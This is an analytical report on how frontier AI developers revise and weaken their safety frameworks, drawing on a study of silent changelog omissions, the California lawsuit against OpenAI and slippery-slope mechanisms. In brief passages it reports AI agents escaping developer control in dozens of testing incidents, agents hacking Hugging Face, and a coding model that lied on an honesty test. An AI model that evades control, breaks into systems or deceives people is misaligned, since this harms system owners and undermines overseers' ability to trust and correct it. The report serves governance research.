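California has apparently not yet fined anyone under SB 53, over GPT-5.3-Codex or anything else. The amended RAISE Act isn't in force yet.

California's first major case against a frontier developer relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

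California's suit against OpenAI alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Xinhua mentions no claim under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

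Under the older law, Bonta doesn't have to show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, as he would under SB 53 to prove that OpenAI had misled people about "catastrophic risk". He can also seek court orders to stop the practices, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an "unlawful" practice under the older law.

The fines may be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could count many more violations, however. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct.

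SB 53's reporting rules are hard to evaluate because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly summaries in January 2027, with the companies' names removed.

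## Every revision counted, commitment by commitment

SB 53 doesn't require companies to list what they changed, so readers who want to know have to trust the company's own account or compare the two texts line by line. *Silent Revision*, Zhu's September 2026 study, makes that comparison for most of the public revisions. It measures how often companies loosened a commitment when they revised it, and how often they told readers. The six kinds of material change used here also come from that study.

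### How the study counted

Seven companies have published more than one labelled version of their framework: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each commitment in the older text, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer text that served the same purpose, then searched the newer text for commitments with no predecessor. This produced 710 entries.

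A sentence counted as a commitment if the company promised a practice at any strength, from "must" to "may". Zhu classified each older commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. Relocated commitments remained only in a companion document or a list of recommendations. If a change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening.

Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Posts by employees in a personal capacity didn't count. A change is announced if the reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account points to the right group of commitments but leaves out the direction or the substance. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two rates:

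- strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In Microsoft's February 2026 revision, for example, Zhu found 21 material changes. Microsoft announced three, partly announced five and did not announce the other 13. The strict rate counts the partly announced changes as unannounced, giving 18 ÷ 21, or 86 per cent. The lenient rate counts only the 13 that were not announced at all, giving 13 ÷ 21, or 62 per cent.

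In one of the five partly announced changes, Microsoft replaced a promise to discuss every six months how the framework might need to improve with a promise to do so at least every twelve months. Its changelog said only that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader would know that the schedule had changed but not that the required discussions were now half as frequent. Microsoft was using a legal minimum, the yearly reviews in California's law and the EU code, as its reason for doing less than it had promised.

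### What the companies left out

| Revision | Weaker | Stronger | New | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
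| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| OpenAI 2023 to 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Of the 306 older commitments that changed materially across all twelve pairs, 230 (75 per cent) became weaker, counting removals and relocations as weakening.

The silent rates cover only the eight pairs for which the company published an account. Of the 392 material changes in those pairs, the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is 64 per cent, and the lenient rate, which does not, is 30 per cent. Excluding xAI makes the industry look better. If all 88 of xAI's changes counted as silent, the rates would be 71 and 43 per cent.

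On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance. Companies pointed to the commitments they had weakened about as often as to those they had strengthened, but they were less likely to make clear that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one.

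The evidence for the strict gap is only suggestive. Zhu's significance test treats every change as independent, although changes in one revision usually share the same writers. The gap runs the same way in seven of the eight pairs, and eight coin tosses would give at least seven heads only about 3.5 per cent of the time. But some of those pairs contain very few strengthenings, such as OpenAI's, which has two.

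Leaving a change out of a changelog doesn't prove concealment. Zhu suggests that people who write changelogs describe a revision theme by theme, as they understood it, and lose track of the individual promises under each theme. That would explain why changes are left out, but not why weakenings are left out more often. Organisations may prefer to show what they have added, or the writers may be proudest of the new parts.

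A long explanation didn't prevent gaps. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and the lowest strict rate. Zhu found that the rate tended to fall as the number of separate items in the account rose (a correlation of −0.58), and that the correlation with length was weaker (−0.24). With only eight pairs, neither figure is precise. The first also shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover. Microsoft had the highest rate, though it listed six items, the same number as DeepMind.

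Anthropic has also published marked-up comparisons that show every edit in five other revisions. Zhu checked one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, four of them weakenings. The marked-up text showed all five, but Anthropic's two written summaries of that revision left two unidentified on the strict reading.

### Three quarters of what?

The 75 per cent figure leaves out new commitments and those that stayed the same. Zhu's counts also support much lower figures:

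| What is counted | Weaker | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Older commitments that changed | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| The same, without changes that went both ways | 177 of 252 | 70% |
| Older commitments that changed, plus new ones | 230 of 479 | 48% |
| All older commitments, changed or not | 230 of 537 | 43% |

The third row counts all 173 new commitments as strengthenings. One argument for this is that a company takes on a further obligation when it makes a new promise. If additions were left out, a revision that dropped one vague rule and introduced ten strict ones would count only as a weakening.

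But this total gives a new "may" the same weight as a lost "will". Some additions replace what the company removed. Anthropic, for example, made 26 new commitments in the revision that withdrew its promise to pause. Other additions may only restate what the law now requires. A single revision by Meta accounts for 57 of the 173 additions, and without it the share would be 55 per cent. The count for Naver is probably too high as well, because its 2024 framework survives in English only as a summary page.

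Meta's April 2026 revision also shows why no share of this kind can measure lost protection. Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened, but one of the eleven it weakened was its central rule not to release a model that posed a high risk. It may now release such a model if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate, a change it stated openly in its changelog. Under the older text, Meta already had to work on reducing the risk to moderate, so the change is less drastic than it first looks. It still matters far more than the change to the timing of Microsoft's meetings, though each counts as one weakening.

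Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. The two material ones were both in a file that Meta replaced in March 2025. One narrowed the framework's scope so that it no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones.

### Google DeepMind loosens, then tightens

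Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, had noticed some of the same changes earlier. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the project, so the team rescored them, compared the old and new texts, and found that both companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification.

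The team gave its highest score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. It did not score version 3.0, but mentioned it as an example of a company loosening its commitments and giving extensive reasons. That is compatible with Zhu's finding that most of the changes in version 3.0 were silent, since Anthropic explained why it had dropped its main promise but did not list everything else it had changed.

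At Google DeepMind, the clearest example is the threshold for models that speed up AI research.

| Version | A model crosses the threshold if it… |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

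Losing the fixed baseline matters more than losing the "2x", which was only an example. Suppose AI progress averaged 10 units a year from 2020 to 2024 and has since risen to 16. Under version 2.0, a rate of 20 would be double the baseline. Under version 3.0, the company could use 16 as the "historical" rate, and 20 would be an increase of only a quarter.

The company also deleted "can" from the threshold. A model able to speed up research but not yet used for it could cross the old threshold but not the new one. Early-warning tests are supposed to flag a model before it crosses the threshold. When it announced the new version, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

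Version 2.0 had also named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) assigns these decisions to "the appropriate governance function", so outsiders can't tell who approves a release. It also added a competitor clause. When the company judges whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release, it may consider that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards.

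Version 3.1, from April 2026, mostly strengthened the commitments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It also recommends better security for models that cross the misuse thresholds, including protection against insiders. Under version 3.0, the company would accept a dangerous model's risk "if, for example," certain conditions were met. Version 3.1 drops "for example", which makes the conditions look more like requirements.

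The revision did not restore the old baseline or the names of the councils, and it loosened a few other rules. If a model sets off an early warning but still seems far from the danger level, the company's response may now include moving the warning threshold. The company also changed its promise to update the framework at least once a year to a promise to review it.

Google DeepMind announced eight of version 3.1's ten strengthenings. On the strict reading, it announced none of that version's six weakenings and none of the 17 in version 3.0.

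Version 3.1 also changed a rule that Google had recently had to defend. Version 3.0 called for a further risk assessment if a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project checks whether AI companies follow their policies and keeps a public log, Watchtower, of edits to them, including unannounced ones. Gallagher describes one of its cases, from February 2026, when Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent.

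Google told the Midas Project that its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had done additional safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project took the release as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

Two months later, Google DeepMind added a second condition to the rule. An assessment is now required only if the company also believes that the improvement could undermine its case for accepting the model's risks. In version 3.0 that possibility was the reason for the assessment, but now the company has to judge it beforehand. No public evidence links this edit to the dispute over Deep Think.

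### xAI's four revisions

xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing an account of any revision. In a draft dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) said it planned to release an updated version within three months. It took six.

According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft committed xAI to having outside experts test its safeguards. The August version says only that the company "may" give vetted outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "may notify", and removed the draft's capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills, although the draft was meant to apply only to models not yet in development.

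The August version did set one clear limit, which was that xAI would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it works as an agent, as coding models often do.

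In December 2025 xAI still had the limit and planned to add others based on different tests. In June 2026 it replaced the figure with a statement that it "applies a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk". A single honesty test may have been a poor measure of whether a model was safe to release. But outsiders could show that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded the old limit, and they have no comparable way to check whether a model meets the new criteria.

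Zhu's method leaves out some smaller edits. In December, xAI (2025) listed best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among the standards it referred to. By June, xAI (2026) had dropped them from the list. This isn't a material change under Zhu's rules because the list begins with "such as".

The June revision may also raise a legal question. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it, 24 of them weakenings. SB 53's duty to justify material changes had been in force for six months, but Zhu found no explanation for the revision. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law.

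Elsewhere, too, companies' accounts of their revisions have not become noticeably more complete since SB 53 took effect. The strict silent rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

### How reliable the counts are

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then settled the doubtful cases and used further runs of Claude, along with two other Claude models, to check the results. No other person coded the texts independently. The checks show that different models apply the rules Zhu wrote in much the same way, but not that the rules are the right ones.

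The models agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether a company had announced a change or only partly announced it. On this last question, two of them fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate was especially sensitive to such judgements, and fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent.

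The finding that most changes weakened a commitment is more robust. Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings, but the share is still 67 per cent when those revisions are excluded. In a sample of fifty entries, coding by the two other Claude models gave shares of 77 and 78 per cent, compared with 85 per cent under Zhu's final codes.

Zhu's results for Google DeepMind and xAI don't independently confirm those of Stelling and colleagues, because Zhu used some of their examples to set the coding standard. Zhu also didn't study any other industry. Banks or social media companies might leave out just as much when they revise their policies, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually high.

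### Does each revision loosen more than the last?

If loosening a framework generally made further loosening more likely, the share of weakenings might rise from one revision to the next. Zhu traced more than one revision at only three companies:

| Company | Share of changed commitments that became weaker, in order |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82%, then 93% |
| Google DeepMind | 74%, then 38% |
| xAI (after the first draft) | 63%, then 25%, then 71% |

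The three companies show no common trend. This is only a crude test, because one important rule could weaken step by step while the rest of the document improved. Zhu also didn't trace every revision, and Anthropic's two figures skip versions 2.1 and 2.2. Still, a general slide towards weaker frameworks should be hard to reverse, but Google DeepMind partly reversed its own within seven months.

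## Which mechanisms the cases show

Counting revisions shows how often companies loosened their commitments, but not why. Each mechanism should leave its own signs, so comparing the cases can show which ones were probably at work. The table uses three grades:

- Documented: public evidence shows that somebody used or cited an earlier loosening to bring about a later one.
- Consistent: the record has some of the expected signs, but another explanation fits about as well.
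- No sign: the public record has none of the expected signs so far.

| Mechanism | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework | Google DeepMind and xAI | Military bans | EU rules | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-lowering | Consistent | Consistent | No sign | Documented | No sign | Documented |
| Unstable middle | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Small-change tolerance | Consistent | No sign | Consistent | No sign | No sign | No sign |
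| Attitude-altering | No sign | Consistent | Consistent | No sign | Consistent | Consistent |
| Normalisation of deviance | Consistent | No sign | Consistent | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Political power | No sign | No sign | No sign | Consistent | No sign | Consistent |
| Momentum | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Vagueness | Consistent | No sign | Consistent | No sign | No sign | No sign |
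| Competitor clause | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign |

Even a documented link doesn't prove that the later step would have failed without the earlier one. Governor Hochul built New York's law on California's text, but without that text she might have vetoed the bill. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, which suggests that their acceptance made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic when it refused, but he may have been bluffing.

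OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex also looks like a documented link. But a slippery slope must leave protection lower than it started, and this release may not have done so, because the revision OpenAI relied on also introduced the disputed safeguards.

The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Its 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the October 2024 revision broadened this escape clause. The clause now applied whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, two researchers at GovAI were less concerned than other critics, partly because the escape clause had always made the promise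 conditional. The broader clause may therefore have reduced the damage to Anthropic's reputation.

But Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month before Anthropic dropped its duty to define ASL-4 tests in version 2.1. Dropping that duty therefore can't have prompted the rewrite. At most, it made a rewrite he already wanted easier to publish.

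At Google DeepMind and xAI, the mechanism with the clearest signs is normalisation of deviance. xAI deleted its limit on dishonesty after releasing a model that exceeded it, and Google narrowed its rule on new assessments after the dispute over Deep Think. Google also relied on an older model's assessment. Repeated comparisons of this kind drive a vagueness slope, but this case shows only one. Zhu found 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds across the industry, and a recurring pattern of companies removing numbers from thresholds.

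People are more likely to tolerate small changes that a company doesn't announce. As Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. However, nobody has shown that critics would have blocked the same changes if a company had made them all at once.

The political-power cases are weaker evidence. The Pentagon excluded the only supplier that had objected, and California chose not to create a dedicated regulator. Each decision left one fewer likely opponent of further loosening, but neither has yet led to any.

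### Clauses that spread without anyone using them

Competitor clauses spread quickly. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework explicitly or implicitly compared their own risks with those of competitors' models. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published relevant wording in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April.

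This could be an attitude-altering slope if each company took the earlier clauses as evidence that such a clause was acceptable. But so many frameworks appeared together because signatories of the Seoul pledge were due to publish them by February 2025. The companies also had the same reason to want such a clause, since safeguards cost money and rivals may not pay for them.

No company appears to have publicly invoked its clause to lower its safeguards, so there is no sign of the mechanism yet. Williams and colleagues describe two ways it could start. One company's defection could lead many others to cut their safeguards at the same time, or small increases in risk could accumulate unnoticed, which they call a "boiling frog" effect.

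They also doubt the clauses' assumption that copying a rival's weaker safeguards adds little risk. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, probably grow with the number of users. If two models each have 100 million users and harm one in a million, they harm 200 people in total. The second company can't excuse the harm to its 100 users by pointing to the first company.

### Common pressure as a rival explanation

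The companies all faced much the same competitors, customers and politics. If these pressures weakened every commitment, the order of the steps may not matter. Gallagher recounts that in July 2024, before Anthropic's first revision, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard safety policies that became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns, an argument that does not depend on one weakening making the next more likely.

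Later events fit the prediction quite well. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed its change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) notes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions.

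If earlier steps also contributed to later ones, we would expect people who wanted a later step to have cited them. Hochul and Hegseth did something like this, and European companies borrowed the phrase "stop the clock" from an earlier delay. But no AI company appears to have publicly justified loosening its framework by citing its own previous revision or a rival's. This is only weak evidence against a slippery slope, because a company has little reason to admit that it loosened its framework because a rival did.

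A slope should also make later steps come faster or meet less protest. The first four gaps between versions of Anthropic's policy were 392, 167, 44 and 286 days. After version 3.0, they were 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. However, the later revisions also tightened some rules, and they then seem to have stopped, since Zinner found no version newer than July's on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November. AI was also improving faster by 2026, so the company might have revised its policy more often even without a slope.

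The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them did not rise either. In Zhu's data, it was 78 per cent in revisions before 2026 and 72 per cent in revisions since.

Protest didn't fade either. Version 3.0 drew far more criticism than the revisions before it. Mowshowitz, for example, devoted a post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to what it meant for Anthropic to go back on its commitments. But version 3.0 was also a much bigger step, and a fair test of whether protest fades would need to compare two steps of similar size.

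Companies' responses to the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" did not follow the pattern a slippery slope would produce. This is the best test because all the leading suppliers faced the same pressure after taking different earlier steps. OpenAI and Google accepted after removing their military bans, but xAI also accepted, though it apparently had no ban to remove. Anthropic refused, even though it had loosened its military terms in stages.

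The pause pledges give a similar result. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework allowed other measures instead of a pause, while Anthropic kept its stricter promise until 2026, but neither company ended up with a firm duty to pause. In spring 2026, Google DeepMind tightened its framework on balance, and xAI loosened its own soon afterwards. The two companies were competing with each other, and in 2025 both had weakened more commitments than they strengthened.

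Companies under the same pressure made different choices, so that pressure can't be the whole explanation. Their earlier decisions to loosen commitments don't predict those choices either. Differences in leadership, staff and customers may matter more.

One loosening could still make the next somewhat more likely, even if the effect doesn't show up in so few cases. Suppose competition alone gives each company a 30 per cent chance of dropping a rule, and an earlier loosening raises that chance to 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, a researcher would need about 350 companies that had already loosened a rule and about 350 that had not. Only about a dozen companies have published frameworks. For now, better evidence will have to come from records of individual decisions, such as a memo in which someone argues for a change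 because an earlier one went through.

### Were the first promises too ambitious?

Companies wrote their first commitments before they knew how hard those commitments would be to keep. Suppose a company makes ten promises, then finds that five are easy to keep and five are hard. If it relaxes only the hard ones, every change is a weakening, even though no earlier step caused it and competition may not have increased.

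Anthropic describes version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments". Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original goals came from abstract views about what would keep risk low, rather than from what the company could achieve. He also thinks he overestimated political will. The first policies appeared in 2023, when hopes for strict regulation were near their peak. He points out that anyone extrapolating from that year would have expected a very different 2026.

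If this explanation is right, companies should have kept the promises that proved practical. Anthropic did keep its ASL-3 protections, which were demanding but achievable, and gave up its commitment to the higher levels. Companies that started later should also have promised less. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in 2025, and all three already took account of what other models or tools made possible. The companies may have learned from the early frameworks that strict promises were hard to keep, or they may just have copied the escape clauses.

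Loosening should also slow down once a company has corrected its first mistakes. Google DeepMind fits this pattern, but at Anthropic a larger share of the changes weakened commitments in the 2026 rewrite than in the first revision.

A more serious problem with this explanation is that both companies seem to have foreseen at least some of the cost. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to provide alone, and it hoped that governments would help by the time it needed them. So it seems to have misjudged the politics more than the cost. Google knew in 2018 that its weapons pledge meant giving up military business, even if it didn't know how much that business would be worth.

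Even when a promise was overambitious, loosening it can lead to further loosening. Karnofsky wants some friction when Anthropic revises its policy, but less than there was for version 3.0, and he doesn't want people to assume that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. Those changes would make the next loosening easier, whether or not it is a good idea.

### Movement in the other direction

Some commitments held, or became stricter, after a company had loosened others. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under a framework it had weakened the year before. It had already tightened its controls in June 2026, as its models approached its top threshold for biology (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). In September it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over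 safety concerns*).

Google DeepMind mostly strengthened its framework in version 3.1. California and the EU also created legal duties where there had been only voluntary promises. These cases show that one loosening need not lead to another, though they don't rule out a slippery slope.

Public failures may explain part of the tightening. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, and the EU banned "nudification" apps after a scandal over Grok. Reacting to failures is less reassuring than tightening in advance, since the next failure could be much worse.

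The additions also tend to require companies to explain more, whereas the measures they replaced could have stopped a model's release. The Future of Life Institute credits several companies with covering more risks in more detail, but found that the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and took on a duty to publish risk reports. California rejected a bill that would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases, then passed one that requires disclosure.

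The effect on actual safeguards is harder to see. In version 3.0, Anthropic weakened what it had promised to do about more dangerous models, but GovAI emphasises that the company didn't lower any existing protection. Any loss of protection would therefore appear only once Anthropic had such models.

### How the form of a commitment matters

The cases involve different kinds of commitment, and some mechanisms suit one kind better than another.

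| Form | Most open to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with thresholds | Vagueness, small-change tolerance, normalisation of deviance | A company can adjust a test, buffer or definition without touching the main promise |
| Flat ban | Cost-lowering | One exception makes room for contracts and customers that favour the next |
| Company policy | Normalisation of deviance, political power, competitor clauses | A few insiders set the rule, judge the results and can change the rule quickly |
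| Law | Cost-lowering, attitude-altering, unstable middles, momentum | Legislators copy texts, take cues from earlier votes and need majorities |
| Draft | Unstable middles, cost-lowering | Negotiators can trade provisions away before anybody relies on them |
| Adopted rule | Cost-lowering | A delay rewards those who didn't prepare, and they may then want another |

A commitment can belong to several of these categories. A military ban in a usage policy, for example, is a company policy, so a few executives can delete it in a day. It is also a flat ban, which is harder to loosen gradually because anyone can see whether the word "military" is still there.

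Narrower bans are more open to vagueness. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use didn't violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. If the human's part in such decisions shrank a little each time, each use would resemble the last, and it would be hard to say when the ban on autonomous warfare applied.

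Laws change more slowly than company policies, but a weak law can affect many companies at once because each can point to its lower standard. Microsoft did this when it cut back its regular discussions of its framework.

The main difficulty with drafts is choosing a baseline, because some of the later "weakening" can be ordinary bargaining. An adopted rule gives a firmer baseline because people have begun to plan around it. The EU's delay of its high-risk rules is therefore a better case for detecting step-by-step weakening than the code's three drafts. The next deadline for those rules is in December 2027.

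## Telling justified revision from erosion

A company that never revised its safety framework would be making a mistake, because any framework contains guesses about future models, and some of those guesses will be wrong. A test may stop separating dangerous models from harmless ones, or a safeguard may annoy many ordinary users while stopping few attackers. Two GovAI researchers who worried about version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy still thought it was good that the company kept revising it.

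A revision that weakens a rule is justified if it follows from new evidence or from a better way to reach the same aim, and it is erosion if it lowers protection without such grounds. The same edit could be either, and Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell which when a company publishes no changelog and no reasons. They add that a company might tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public document.

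### What probability theory can show

Suppose a company has outside experts test each model for ten days, because that is its best estimate of how long they need. If it expected the next year's evidence to lower that estimate to eight days on average, its best estimate today would already be eight. A company that revises its rule only on evidence therefore can't expect the rule to become looser on average.

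Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, sets out the general rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If H is a claim and E is some evidence that may or may not turn up, then:

P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)

Suppose the company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its models have a certain dangerous ability. A planned test has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the ability if it exists, and will find nothing if it doesn't. The test therefore has a 20 per cent chance of finding the ability, which would raise the company's estimate to 100 per cent. It has an 80 per cent chance of finding nothing, which would lower the estimate to 25 per cent. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, is (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 25) = 40 per cent, the same as the company's original estimate.

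The rule excludes only changes that are predictable on average. The company knows before the test that it will probably be less worried afterwards, but this doesn't break the rule, because the less likely change, an increase in worry, would be four times as large.

The same can happen to a commitment. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that next year's evidence will justify cutting the ten days of testing by one, and a 25 per cent chance that it will justify adding three. The expected change is zero. Of four companies in this position, on average three will cut a day and one will add three. Three quarters of the revisions then loosen the rule, even though the average amount of testing stays the same.

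Zhu found that three quarters of changed commitments were weakened. For the changes to balance out, the tightenings would have to be about three times as large as the weakenings on average. That seems unlikely, but nobody has measured their sizes, so we can't tell from the count alone whether companies were following the evidence.

More advanced statistics have the same problem. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) develops tests of whether a person's changing probabilities could come from rational learning. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 per cent, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational learner, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example of the dangerous ability, both are 0.09. Among more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, Augenblick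 and Rabin found 20 per cent more movement than they would expect from rational learners.

This test works because probabilities run from 0 to 1. For estimates of a quantity with no known scale, Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of changes could be likely for some rational learner. Safety commitments have no agreed scale either, so nobody can say how many new reports equal one abandoned pause. Even with probabilities, a single series of very small changes can never fail the test, so statistics are least useful for judging a long run of small loosenings, the pattern that worries critics most.

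A rule can also loosen predictably for a good reason. If the company's best estimate is 10 days but it requires 14 because it is unsure, it can expect to cut the extra four as it learns more. When it sets the rule, it should be able to explain how large the margin is and what it would need to learn to remove it. Growing capabilities, however, are a reason to tighten rules, since more dangerous models need stronger safeguards.

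The rule is therefore most useful before a revision. One can ask a company whether it expects its next revision to be stricter or looser on average and, if looser, why it hasn't already made the change.

### Six questions to ask about a revision

The reasons for a revision say more about whether it was justified than whether it loosens or tightens the commitment. A reviewer can start by checking whether the company learned something after it made the promise. A new test result or an incident counts for more than a new argument from old facts, though the argument may still be right. It also helps to separate evidence about danger from evidence about cost. A company can drop a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, but if the safeguard is only expensive, the company should first look for a cheaper way to get the same protection. The weakness of checking for new evidence is that AI changes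 so fast that a company can nearly always find some to cite.

A reason is more convincing if the company named it beforehand, because it can't have invented the reason to excuse this change. Anthropic did this with a clause that let it lower its safeguards if rivals were careless. Under version 2.2, using the clause would also require Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. But a reason named beforehand doesn't justify a change if its condition hasn't been met, and one as broad as "our understanding has evolved" would cover almost anything. A reason the company didn't foresee can still be a good one.

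Timing matters too, because a company has most to gain from loosening a rule that is about to apply. But staff also find a rule's flaws when they prepare to follow it. Suppose half of all loosenings are erosion, and companies make 90 per cent of those at the last moment, compared with 30 per cent of the justified ones. Three quarters of last-minute loosenings would then be erosion. Late timing is therefore a good reason to demand a fuller explanation, but it isn't enough to conclude that a loosening is erosion.

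Another question is whether the company would have accepted the same kind of reason for tightening the rule. Yudkowsky's essay opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how people judged the accused. They took a woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, but they also took calm as proof, since witches pretend to be innocent, so her behaviour was not evidence of guilt. Similarly, a company that takes a year without incidents as a sign that its safeguards are too strict must take a serious incident as a sign that they were too weak. However, where a mistake could be irreversible, it makes sense to require less evidence to tighten a rule than to loosen it.

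If a revision removed a protection, one should ask what replaced it and whether the replacement does the same job. A duty to publish a report, for example, can't stop a release the way a pause commitment could. This comparison needs judgement, because a new safeguard may work better than the old one in some cases and worse in others.

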